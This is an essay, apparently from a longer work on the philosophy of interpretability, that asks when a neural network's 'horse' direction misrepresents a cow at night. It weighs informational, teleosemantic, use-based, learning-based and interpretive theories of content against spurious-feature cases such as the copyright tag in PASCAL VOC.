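The disjunction reduces uncertainty more, so all six firings on night cows count as correct. If only one night cow activates the direction, the starting uncertainty is *H*(96/1,000) = 0.456. The average uncertainty left is 0.040 for "horse" and 0.060 for the disjunction. "Horse" therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.416 and the disjunction by 0.396, so the firing on the cow counts as an error.

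| Night cows that trigger it | Score | "Horse" | "Horse or night cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Recall | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 of 10 | Precision | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 10 | Mutual information | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 6 of 10 | Recall | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 6 of 10 | Precision | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 10 | Mutual information | 0.39 | 0.43 |

This measure counts a mistake as an error only if it is rare, because a systematic mistake becomes part of the content. With two night cows, "horse" still leads the disjunction by 0.410 to 0.402, but with three the disjunction leads by 0.408 to 0.405. A third firing on a night cow would therefore turn the previous two from errors into correct detections. The measure improves on the crude causal theory, which allows no errors, but it doesn't count systematic mistakes as errors, and those are often the ones that people studying a network most want to find.

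Under intersection over union, "horse" still scores higher with three or four night cows, and the disjunction scores higher only with five or more. If the direction fires on three night cows, whether it has made any errors therefore depends on which formula the researcher chose.

The result also depends on what else is in the collection. Suppose the direction fires on two night cows, and we add 99,000 pictures of neither horses nor cows, none of which makes it fire. Its mutual information is now 0.01048 bits with "horse" and 0.01053 bits with the disjunction, so the disjunction scores higher. If the content is "horse", the two firings on cows become more surprising as we add non-horses that don't make the direction fire. It seems wrong that whether the network was mistaken about a cow could depend on pictures of kitchens and beaches.

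### Theories designed to allow for error

Two philosophical theories use statistics like these to make room for misrepresentation. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it this time. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, write the theory as two conditions. A state *R*<sub>i</sub> represents *S*<sub>i</sub> if

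Pr(*R*<sub>i</sub> | *S*<sub>i</sub>) > Pr(*R*<sub>i</sub> | *S*<sub>j</sub>) for every other thing *S*<sub>j</sub>, and

Pr(*S*<sub>i</sub> | *R*<sub>i</sub>) > Pr(*S*<sub>i</sub> | *R*<sub>j</sub>) for every other state *R*<sub>j</sub>.

The upper condition compares recall across the different things that might activate one state, while the lower condition compares how reliably different states indicate one thing. Suppose the network also has a direction for four-legged animals in general, which fires on all 100 horse images and on 300 images of other animals. An image that activates this direction has a 25 percent chance of showing a horse, compared with 94 percent for the horse direction, so under the lower condition only the horse direction can represent horses.

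Usher describes the theory in terms of mutual information, but that term is used for two measures. Roche and Sober point out that some philosophers use it for a single pairing of a state with a thing, log<sub>2</sub> [Pr(firing | horse) / Pr(firing)], whereas information theorists average over every combination of firing or not firing with horse or no horse. The worked example used the average. For a single pairing, Pr(firing) is the same for every candidate content, so the measure ranks candidates by recall. On Usher's theory, then, "horse" ranks first even when six night cows activate the direction.

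This also allows for states that are wrong most of the time. *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) gives the example of a bird whose "cat" state often occurs when no cat is there. Suppose a cat is present 1 percent of the time, and the state occurs 90 percent of the time when there is a cat and 20 percent of the time when there isn't. A cat is present in only about 4 percent of the cases where the state occurs. But the state still represents cats, because it is more likely to occur when there is a cat than when there isn't. Eliasmith proves that this holds however rare cats are.

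Usher (2004) later defended the theory in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, arguing that error is a normal result of noisy categorisation and does not require a malfunction. A network with fixed weights and no randomness has no such noise. It can only have an error rate across different pictures, so it matters how one sorts the pictures into kinds.

In Eliasmith's account, a state's content is the set of causes on which it depends most "under all stimulus conditions", and its referent on a given occasion is whatever it depends on most under the conditions at the time. The state misrepresents when the two differ. For example, one neuron in a blowfly depends most on horizontal movement across the visual field. If an experimenter flashes a series of still lights fast enough to look like movement, the neuron refers to the flashes and misrepresents them as movement.

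Eliasmith would reject "horse or cow at night" as a candidate because "at night" describes a viewing condition, and it makes no sense to ask how a state depends on night cows under all conditions, including daylight. The proper rival is "horse or cow". Suppose that 200 of the 890 other images show cows by day, and none of them makes the direction fire. The mutual information is then 0.19 bits for "horse or cow" and 0.39 bits for "horse", so "horse" is the better candidate even though six of the ten night cows make the direction fire.

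This is a good answer to the case of the cow at night, but it wouldn't help with mules. If the direction fires on nearly every mule in any light, "horse or mule" is a legitimate candidate and will probably be selected. Eliasmith accepts this kind of result. He says that someone who calls every cat a dog is wrong by other people's standards but not by their own. He adds that "dog or cat" is a disjunction only in our vocabulary, which is much the same point as the one about "black" and "mine" in Othello. But then a network's most thorough confusions count as errors only by our standards, and the aim was to find a standard that belonged to the network.

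Artiga and Sebastián raise a harder case for Usher's theory. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, and predators that avoid bees avoid it too. As imitators multiply, a bee's appearance protects it less, so bees might evolve to look less like the typical bee. Droneflies would then trigger the predator's state more reliably than bees do, and on Usher's theory the state would mean "dronefly". It would then be hard to explain why the predator refuses to eat something it represents as a harmless fly. The night cow example can have the same result. If all ten night cows trigger the direction, "night cow" has a recall of 1 against 0.95 for "horse", so on Usher's theory the direction means "night cow" and its 95 firings on horses are all mistakes.

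They also object that on such theories one could change the content of an animal's mental state by "simply killing some bees". This objection applies to average mutual information, as the 99,000 extra pictures show, but it doesn't seem to apply to Usher's ranking, because the chance that a bee sets off the state does not depend on how many bees there are.

Usher's lower condition also has the awkward consequence that no two states can have the same content. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a visual and an auditory state that both track the path of a moving object. If one is even slightly more reliable, the other does not represent the path. Similarly, if one layer of a network passes information about horses to the next and the copy is slightly less noisy, the original would no longer represent horses.

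### Roche and Sober's hard problem

Roche and Sober proved in their 2019 article that the probabilistic theories they examined can't solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem, which is to explain why a state means the horse and not a nearer or further cause. They call solving both "the hard problem". People sometimes misread this result as a proof that probability can't solve the disjunction problem.

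The disjunction and distality tests apply to *purely probabilistic causal theories*. Such a theory picks a state's content using only a list of candidate contents, all of them possible causes of the state, and the probabilities connecting them with the state. In the disjunction test, the candidates are *X*, *Y* and "*X* or *Y*", where *X* and *Y* cannot both be true and the state sometimes occurs with each. A theory passes if it picks *X* alone for at least one possible set of probabilities. The distality test is similar, but *X* is in the middle of a causal chain. Each link in the chain raises the probability of the later ones, and given whether a nearer cause is present, the further causes make no difference to the probability of the state.

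Roche and Sober start from eight theories, two of which are equivalent:

| The content is whatever ... | Passes the disjunction test | Passes the distality test |
|---|---|---|
| is certain, given the state | No | No |
| makes the state certain | Yes | No |
| makes the state more probable | Yes | No |
| is most probable, given the state | No | Yes |
| makes the state most probable | Yes | No |
| gains the most probability from the state | Yes | No |
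| adds the most probability to the state | Yes | No |

The paper counts the rules "makes the state most probable" and "adds the most probability to the state" as different theories, but they always agree because the state's initial probability is the same for every candidate. Treating them as one theory would not change the paper's conclusion. The paper also tests 240 combinations of two or more rules, joined with "and" or "or", and none passes both tests.

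Recall fails the distality test because a horse can affect the direction only through the pixels. The recall of "horse" is therefore an average of the rates at which the direction fires with and without a horse-like pattern of pixels, so it must be below the higher rate. Suppose 90 percent of horses produce the pattern, and the direction fires on 99 percent of images with it and 1 percent of images without it. The recall of "horse" is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, lower than the 0.99 for the pattern. Average mutual information fails for a similar reason, since no cause can share more information with the state than the nearer cause through which it acts.

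Choosing the most probable content, given the state, can avoid this. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, the probability given the state is 0.676 for *X*, 0.637 for the further cause and 0.632 for the nearer one. But this rule maximises precision, so it always ranks the disjunction higher. Its success with distality also doesn't carry over to a deterministic network if the candidates include "pixels of the kind that make this direction fire". That content is true of exactly the images that trigger the direction, so it has perfect recall and precision, and no content can have higher mutual information with the firing.

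Passing the disjunction test is also a small achievement, as Roche and Sober acknowledge. The rule of picking the content that gains the most probability passes in an example where the state lowers the probability of *Y* from 0.649 to 0.216. But a firing raises the probability of a night cow from 1 percent to about 6 percent. "Horse" gains 0.84 and the disjunction gains 0.89, so the rule picks the disjunction.

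Roche and Sober found one theory that passes both tests. It scores a content by Pr(*X* | *B*)<sup>2</sup> − Pr(*X*)<sup>2</sup>, where *B* is the occurrence of the state. They do not recommend it, because nothing explains why one should square the probabilities. It also fails a stricter disjunction test in which *X* and *Y* each make the state more probable, as horses and night cows do. They still think the search is worth continuing, and compare it to a scientific research programme that has not yet solved all its problems.

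### Restricting the candidates to natural properties

All these theories take a list of candidates as given, so another option is to shorten the list. Artiga and Sebastián discuss a 1999 theory of Robert Rupert's that uses only recall but allows only natural kinds as contents, which permits "horse" and rules out "horse or cow at night." This would help with the earlier collection in which the direction fired on 80 percent of horses and 80 percent of night cows. Cows at night are not a natural kind, but cows are, and the direction fired on only 40 of the 550 cows, or 7 percent, so "horse" has the higher recall.

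The restriction does this by adding which groupings are real kinds, a fact about the world that is not in the probabilities. It has to be an outright ban, because a milder preference for simple contents would fail against a systematic error as evidence for the disjunction accumulates. With six night cows in 1,000 images, the disjunction is ahead by 0.036 bits per image, or 36 bits in total. If the extra "or" carried a penalty of 50 bits, "horse" would still score higher, but with 10,000 images in the same proportions, the disjunction's lead before the penalty would be about 360 bits.

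Artiga and Sebastián doubt that a ban on unnatural contents solves the distality problem. If photons and states of the early visual system count as natural kinds, they remain candidates and will usually score higher than the horse. If they don't count, nothing could represent them, although some states surely do. Rupert counts any kind useful to a successful science as natural, so his theory probably faces the first difficulty. Eliasmith appeals to simplicity instead, arguing that "the dog" is a much simpler answer than a complicated set of photons reflected off the dog. He also points out that dogs make noises and smell, but this doesn't help with a network that receives only pixels.

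For networks, the more serious problem is that many of the best-supported contents are not natural kinds, such as a curve at a certain angle, "my disc on this square", or "thing that people caption with 'pool'". One could allow any simple property instead, but simplicity depends on the vocabulary, and a network's vocabulary may be nothing like ours. For an image network, being a certain pixel pattern could easily be a simpler property than being a horse.

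A ban on disjunctive contents would also exclude some that are correct. Rupert allows an exception when two kinds trigger a state about equally often and far more often than anything else. Artiga and Sebastián reply that a predator that regularly mistakes droneflies for bees would meet this condition, although its state is unambiguous and wrong about half the time. Schulte's 2018 theory of perception uses a "naturalness" condition for a similar purpose, and *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the condition is ad hoc. The objection seems right if the only reason for the condition is that it excludes contents we had already decided were wrong.

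A better reason for excluding a candidate would be that it does not help to explain anything the system can do. *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (Heemskerk, 2024) defends the view that a representation's content is whatever it shares the most mutual information with, but says that one must first narrow down the candidates using the system's functions. If the task is recognising faces, the candidates are the things that could explain how the system recognises them. For the horse direction, this would mean finding out what the rest of the network does when that direction fires.

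## Taking the standard of correctness from training, use or the interpreter

A record of firings shows what the horse direction does, but calling a firing an error also requires a standard for what the direction should have done. Some philosophers base this standard on how the state came about, and others on what the rest of the system does with it or how further learning would change it. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks the standard comes from whoever is interpreting the system.

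### What made the direction fire during training

In 1981, Dretske proposed that a state acquires its content during a learning period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a learner whose teacher presents real dogs in good light, along with foxes and stuffed toys, until a state in the learner responds only to dogs. Learning then ends, and the state means "dog". If a fox later triggers the state, the learner has mistaken it for a dog. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, writes the condition as Pr(*F* | *N*) = 1, where *N* is the state and *F* is what it comes to mean. The probability has to be 1 during learning but can drop afterwards, which makes error possible.

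For a network, the learning period would be training, and errors could occur in deployment. If every training picture that made the direction fire showed a horse, then the direction means "horse", and firing on a cow at night in deployment is an error.

Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends. Children use words both correctly and incorrectly for years, and Buckner adds that experts go on improving for decades. A network seems to fit Dretske's account better than a child does, because its weights stop changing after a definite last update. But early in training almost every direction fires on the wrong things, and many networks still make mistakes on their training data at the end. The probability that a feature is present when its direction fires may never reach 1, or may reach it only late in training. In the second case Fodor's objection still applies, because somebody has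 to decide which part of training counts as the learning period.

Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a fox sets off the learner's "dog" state just after training ends. The same fox would have set it off during training too, so it seems just as reasonable to say that the learner acquired a state meaning "dog or fox", which is true of the fox. Similarly, a cow at night would have made the horse direction fire if it had been in the training set.

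With a network, one can calculate what would have happened next. Take an invented detector with two inputs, which are 1 or 0 depending on whether the picture contains a horse-like outline and whether it contains horns. It computes a score *s* and turns it into a probability *p* that the picture shows a horse:

*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × outline + *w*<sub>2</sub> × horns + *b*

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>)

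The detector fires when *p* is above 0.5.

1. The training set contains only horses, which have the outline and no horns, and empty fields, which have neither. Since the horns input is always 0, training never changes *w*<sub>2</sub>, which started at 0.
2. By the end, a horse gets a score of 2.20, so *p* = 0.90. A night cow has the outline and horns, but horns add nothing to the score, so it also gets 0.90 and the detector fires.
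3. Now we train the detector on one night cow with the label 0, for "not a horse". With a step size of 1, each weight goes down by (*p* − label) × input, which is 0.90 for *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* alike.
4. The cow's score drops to 2.20 − 2.70 = −0.50, so *p* = 0.38 and the detector no longer fires. The horse's score drops to 2.20 − 1.80 = 0.40, so *p* = 0.60 and it still does.

Fodor is right that the cow would have set off the detector when it first appeared, but training would then have changed the detector. The change might not last. If further training on horses raised their probability back to 0.90, the cow's would rise to 0.79 and the detector would fire on it again, so night cows would have to keep appearing in training to prevent this. Real training also uses much smaller steps, so a single cow just before the end of training, the case closest to Fodor's example,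 would barely change the detector.

The correction also depended on the label. If the trainer had labelled the cow "horse", all three weights would have gone up by 0.10 and the detector would have responded more strongly to night cows. Fodor complained that Dretske's theory covertly relies on what the teacher intended the learner to learn, although the theory was supposed to explain meaning without assuming any. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) describes an imaginary network, SmartCredit, which learns to rate borrowers from the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With a different training set, the same program could have learned to evaluate people's political affiliation.

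Fodor's complaint has less force against the network that removes noise from photographs, because the training target is the clean photograph. If the network outputs a horse where the clean photograph has a cow, the measured error is large, regardless of what anyone intended it to learn.

A training run that included night cows would have produced a different network. The actual run included none, so Pr(horse | firing) and Pr(horse or night cow | firing) were both 1. If only actual training cases count, they fit both contents equally well. If possible cases also count, the direction never strictly indicated horses, because a night cow would have made it fire even during training.

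Dretske's later theory (1988) drops the demand for a perfect correlation. Learning gives a state control over behaviour because the state indicates something, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that thing. The theory allows for mistakes during learning, but Buckner doubts that it gives the state a single content. A state that makes a bird peck may indicate, to different degrees, a housefly, a fly, prey, and a small dark moving speck. All of these correlate with getting fed, and learning from rewards is sensitive only to how strongly they do. Dretske recognised that unless the function is definite, one can excuse any error by revising one's account of what the state was supposed to indicate.

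### What training selected the direction for

Teleosemantics bases content on function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories derive the standards for content from functional standards like this one, which are supposed to describe how things are without prescribing anything.

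Most networks learn by *gradient descent*, which changes each weight *w* a little at a time:

*w* ← *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the network did on the training examples, η is the step size, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss would increase if *w* did. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that gradient descent is enough like natural selection to give the weights functions. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights towards a lower loss, because both processes separate normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal.

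In one respect, networks suit teleosemantics better than brains do. Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape anything as detailed as a few neurons' response to dogs, but gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight. Still, some directions may be side effects that did nothing to reduce the loss, like the noise a heart makes. Removing the horse direction and measuring the training loss again would help to show whether it is one of them. If the loss stays the same, there is little reason to think the direction has a function.

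Even if a direction in activation space has a function, the training data may not settle what that function is. An example affects the weights only through the activations it produces and the resulting loss. If no training picture shows a cow at night, the weight updates are the same whether we describe the direction as detecting "horses", "horses or cows at night", or "horse-like outlines".

Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with frogs. A frog snaps at flies but also at small metal pellets. Bergman points out that the frog's state doesn't seem to mean "pellet", even though a pellet may well cause it reliably. It could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". If it means "fly", responding to a pellet is an error but responding to a poisonous fly is not. If it means "food", both are errors, and if it means "small dark moving thing", neither is. Where frogs evolved, small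 dark moving things were mostly flies and flies were food, so a frog that responded to any of these would have eaten equally well. Its evolutionary history therefore leaves the state's function indeterminate, and PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* calls this inability to assign definite functions the main objection to teleological theories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines rabbits that have evolved a state that makes them freeze when they see a dog. A sceptic could say that the state might equally mean "dog-lookalike". One reply is that real dogs eat rabbits and lookalikes don't, so avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' survival. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two leading defenders of teleosemantics, developed replies of this sort in the 1990s. But the best explanation may then be that the state picks out predators of a certain kind, whether or not they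 are dogs, and Nicholas Agar has made a rejoinder of this sort. The same problem arises with the frog, because flies kept its ancestors alive by being nutritious.

Millikan and Neander also disagree about which system determines a representation's content. For Millikan, it is the system that uses the representation. The frog's snapping and digesting benefit it only if it catches food, which favours "food" as the content. In her later work, Neander derives the content of a perceptual state from what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, which favours "small dark moving thing".

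One could accept that the content is indeterminate. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* objects that this would probably leave many unconscious states in human brains without definite contents too, which conflicts with the best theories in cognitive science. For a network, the indeterminacy also creates a practical problem when a horse-like outline appears without a horse, as with the night cow.

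The choice of function also affects whether the frog was wrong or just unlucky. If its state means "small dark moving thing", the state was true of the pellet, and the frog was unlucky to encounter one. Dretske discussed the same issue in 1986 using bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, following the earth's magnetic field leads them down, away from the oxygen near the surface that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to it. In that case, the magnets misrepresent if their function is to show where there is little oxygen, but if it is to show the direction of the local magnetic field, they are right and the bacteria are unlucky.

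Malfunction is a bad test for misrepresentation in networks, because nothing breaks when a network processes a night cow. Only something like a corrupted weight would count as a malfunction, so by this test a working network could hardly ever misrepresent anything. Millikan rightly points out that a thing can fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, and there is nothing wrong with them. Similarly, if a firing's function was to signal horses, it can be false because of bad luck.

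In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea suggests a way to narrow the function down using *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably across a range of inputs and conditions because of natural selection, learning from feedback or deliberate design. On this account, the content of an internal state is whatever correlation explains how the system achieves the outcome. If the outcome is labelling pictures correctly, the direction's correlation with horses helps to explain it. Adding night cows to the content explains nothing more, since they never contributed to a correct label. The account therefore favours "horse" over "horse or night cow". It less clearly rules out "horse-like outline", because detecting the outline is also part of how the network gets the labels right.

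Many networks go through several stages of training. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe, a chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text (*pretraining*) and then learns to give responses that people or other AI systems rate highly (*fine-tuning*). Imagine that in pretraining a language model develops a direction that fires on medical vocabulary. In fine-tuning, raters prefer answers that recommend a doctor when users describe their own symptoms, and the later layers start to use the direction to produce that recommendation. A user then pastes in a vet's report on a lame horse. The direction fires and the model tells the user to see a doctor. The firing was correct by the standard of pretraining but an error by the standard of fine-tuning.

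Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, think that a state can acquire a new role in this way without anything going wrong. For example, a brain region that may have evolved to represent faces and objects now helps people to read. They accept that there may be more than one legitimate answer to what such a state is for. Where a single answer is needed, it seems best to take the state's function from the latest stage that changed how the network produces or uses it. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that evolved for flying, but we don't consider them faulty just because penguins can't fly. If fine-tuning changed neither the horse direction nor its effects, the direction's function still comes from pretraining.

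### What the later layers do with it

Someone who knows nothing about a network's training can still look at what its downstream system does when the direction fires. In the noise-removing network, the later layers might draw a mane and a long face. That response suits a horse but not a cow, so the content is "horse" and firing on the cow is an error. Now suppose that the same direction, with the same causes, belongs to a network that counts large farm animals by adding one to the total each time the direction fires. This response suits both animals, so a wider content is more plausible and counting the cow is correct. A score based only on what causes the direction to fire could not distinguish these two cases.

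In a language model, the response to an activation is a change in predictions. If the activation makes "mane", "neigh" and "saddle" more likely as the next words, its content is whatever would make those predictions correct.

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. At the lowest level, a state represents anything it carries information about. Their example is the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. If it responded in the same way to electrical sockets that look like faces, then at the lowest level it would represent "face or face-like object" and make no mistake. At the middle level, a representation has to be useful for some task, or in a format that other parts of the system could use. If the task is to recognise other people, the response to a socket is a misrepresentation. At the highest level, the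 state must actually influence what the system does. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, researchers would look for the state that made it act as if an object were there.

The difference between usable and used information matters because researchers can often read more from a state than the system itself does. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues in which only part of the information decodable from brain activity was related to behaviour. Suppose the horse direction reaches 3.0 on horses and 1.2 on night cows, with a firing threshold of 1. A probe could easily separate the two, but if the later layers respond in the same way to anything above 1, they won't distinguish them. Baker and colleagues call this kind of mistake *misuse*. The activation contained the information the network needed to identify the cow correctly, so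 a researcher trying to fix the mistake should look at the later layers.

Use is weak as a standard because someone has to say which responses are appropriate. The later layers treat the cow exactly as they treat a horse. If the content were whatever provokes that treatment, it would be something like "thing to draw a mane on", and the cow would qualify. Drawing a mane is a mistake only because the network is supposed to restore the original photograph, and that goal comes from its training or from the people using it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the middle level depends on the researcher's assumptions about the task and offers no way to settle disagreements about them. They add that even showing a state affects behaviour may not reveal its content. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain controls its snapping, but they still disagree about what the activity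 there represents.

### Where further learning would take it

Buckner takes the standard of correctness from how the system will later improve. When his three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so no learning period had given her a state that only cats set off. Yet it seems natural to say that she was thinking of a cat and was wrong. Buckner's explanation is that, as she noticed her mistakes, she would learn to tell tigers from cats, and her concept would track cats more closely.

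On this theory, a state's content is the property in its environment that error correction is systematically likely to make it indicate better, "if it is revised at all". Buckner illustrates this learning with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that predicts its own next inputs and changes its weights when the predictions fail. Learning to predict well leads the network to separate things that have different consequences, and its small middle layer forces it to merge things that have the same consequences. Its states come to indicate clusters of features that reliably occur together, which for simple animals will usually be natural kinds.

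Buckner argues that defining content by error correction and error by content is not circular, because the system never compares its state with the final content. If a decoy sets off someone's "duck" state, they expect quacking and feathers. When these are missing, they can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the state will eventually mean. A revision can itself be a mistake, but it will then cause more failed predictions and probably won't last.

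Buckner excludes *supervised* learning, in which the system receives the right answers from an outside source, because whoever supplies those answers sets the standard of correctness that the theory should explain. This rules out an image classifier trained on human labels, but not networks that predict parts of their own input, such as the next word of a text.

The theory also suggests experiments. Researchers had argued for years about whether some animals represent what others see or only the direction of their gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) taught ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. Later, the ravens hid food of their own while the peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as though another raven were watching, although there was no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that they represented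 seeing, because they had started to use a new cue as a sign of it. Some researchers remain sceptical.

The phrase "if it is revised at all" matters a great deal for a network whose weights are frozen. Fodor observed that frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever. Buckner accepts that if a frog cannot learn from this, its state lacks the kind of content his theory describes and has at most a simpler kind, closer to "small dark moving thing". A frozen network will likewise fire on the same cow at night every time it is presented. If we treat the network like the frog, its activation does not mean "horse", and there may be no error.

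But suppose a developer copies a network, freezes the copy and goes on training the original. At the moment of copying, the two have identical weights and activations, yet on this view only the original would represent horses. The alternative is to ask how the frozen network would change if training resumed. That treats the copies alike, but the answer depends on the data. More photographs of farms might stop the direction firing on cows, while photographs taken only at night might turn it into a detector of large animals. The direction might also split in two, as Buckner allows could happen to a child's concept of cats. His definition relies on the environment to determine which revision is most likely, and a frozen network has no such environment until somebody chooses a new training set.

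Some frozen networks can still correct themselves for a while. Goldstein and Levinstein note that language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. If a model has represented a cow as a horse, a later sentence might lead it to correct the error and stop writing about the animal's mane. Buckner requires a disposition to revise the representation so that the error becomes less likely in future, but this correction is lost when the conversation ends. By his account, Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski require only that the system can detect the error, which the model may well do. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, they treat error detection as evidence of what a state represents. On their view, freezing the weights would matter much less.

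### Content as an interpreter's gloss

Egan's precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* rejects the assumption behind all these proposals, that some special relation connects a state to what it represents. In her view, a scientific theory of vision explains why a mechanism works by describing the mathematical function it computes, how it computes it, and how its states correlate with the organism's normal surroundings. She calls the claim that a state represents an edge a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory with what people wanted to know. States can be accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss.

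For Egan, the frog's three contents therefore don't compete. A theorist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how snapping helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. Likewise, a farmer who uses a network to count horses has good reason to call the firing on the cow an error, while an engineer tracing how the network processes shapes has good reason to call it the correct detection of an outline. On Egan's view, there is no further fact about which of them is right. She also argues that Shea's theory contains a pragmatic element that he doesn't recognise.

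Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that Egan includes vehicles in the scientific theory but not contents, although scientists can't identify the vehicles without assigning contents to them. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something they take to be represented, and then revise their ideas about the signal and its content together. Researchers find a horse direction in much the same way when they train a probe on pictures labelled "horse". In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that scientists have to look for an experimental variable, such as a feature of the stimulus. She can agree to this without holding that the variable is the content. For example, the probes for "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT helped reveal its record of the board, even though "mine" and "yours" later turned out to describe it better. Sparse autoencoders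 also find directions without labels, though researchers still have to interpret the directions.

Heemskerk replies to Egan with a 2017 study of monkeys by Chang and Tsao. Chang and Tsao described faces using 25 measures of shape and 25 of appearance, such as skin texture. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds computed the same function, the *dot product*. It multiplies a list of numbers describing the face, entry by entry, by a list describing what the cell responds to, and adds up the results. Heemskerk argues that because the function was the same, Chang and Tsao must have told the two kinds of cell apart by content. He adds that a content has to be something the rest of the brain can decode, so the choice of content isn't only a matter of the scientist's convenience.

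The example closely resembles a neural network, where measuring an activation along a direction is also a dot product. The horse direction and a car direction differ only in their lists of numbers, and understanding the difference requires knowing what each responds to. But Egan can agree with all of this, because her theory already includes correlations with the environment. She denies that the correlations make some firings mistakes, and the face cells don't show that they do. Restricting contents to what the later layers can decode doesn't help either, because those layers may not be able to distinguish a horse from a cow at night.

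Bielecka and Miłkowski give a better reply, using the example of a student, Alice, who waits at a stop for a bus that was cancelled the day before. Her waiting would seem irrational unless we assume she falsely believes the bus is coming. They also argue that explaining how a system learns from its mistakes requires saying that its representations became more accurate, which was true before anyone interpreted them. This is a good reason to think some errors don't depend on the interpreter, but it works best for systems that pursue goals and correct themselves. It gives much less support to calling a single firing in a frozen image classifier an error.

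The proposals require a researcher to find out quite different things about the network:

| Source of the standard | What one needs to know | The firing on the night cow is an error if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Learning period (Dretske) | Which training data count, and what made the direction fire on them | only horses made it fire then, and something rules out the wider content |
| Selected function (Millikan, Neander, Shea) | The loss at each stage of training, and how the direction helped to reduce it | its function was to signal horses, and not just horse-like outlines |
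| Use | What the later layers do when it fires, and what counts as success | their response suits horses and not cows |
| Future correction (Buckner) | Whether the weights can still change, and on what data and error signal | further learning would make it follow horses more closely |
| Interpreter's gloss (Egan) | What the researcher is trying to explain | "horse" is the useful description for that purpose |

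## Deciding whether a spurious-feature firing is an error

The cow at night is a hard case partly because nothing like it appeared in training. Many other surprising firings are responses to something that was common in the training data. For example, when photographs of horses often contain something else as well, training reinforces a classifier's response to it, and the classifier then responds to it even when there is no horse. Researchers call such a property a *spurious feature*, because it correlates with the intended property in the training data but is not part of it.

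### The copyright tag

In one of the best-known examples, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of system based on Fisher vectors, which are statistics of small image patches. They did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher-vector classifier.

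Lapuschkin and colleagues then divided each classifier's score among the pixels of the picture. The largest shares of the network's score went to the horse and its rider, while the largest shares of the Fisher-vector classifier's score went to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The photographs came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the benchmark's organisers did not notice the tags for many years.

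When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled the car a horse. They also grouped the horse photographs by which pixels had affected the classification. In some groups it depended on a horse and rider, in others on the tag, and in one on the wooden hurdles at riding shows. A disjunctive content for this classifier would therefore need to be at least "horse or tag or hurdle".

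The neural network did not use the tag, but it used another spurious feature. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the edge. Photographs of aeroplanes usually had plain blue margins as a result, and the network learned to use these to recognise aeroplanes. Filling the margins differently strongly affected its output.

### Bird feeders and mountains

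In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for spurious features in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started with the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the output of an image network.

1. They multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight for a class, such as "hummingbird", to get its contribution to that class's score.
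2. They found the directions along which these contributions varied most across the training pictures of the class.
3. For each of ten directions per class, they had a computer alter a plain grey image to increase the value along that direction.
4. A person looked at this image and at the five training pictures with the highest values, and marked the direction as spurious if they consistently showed something other than the class.

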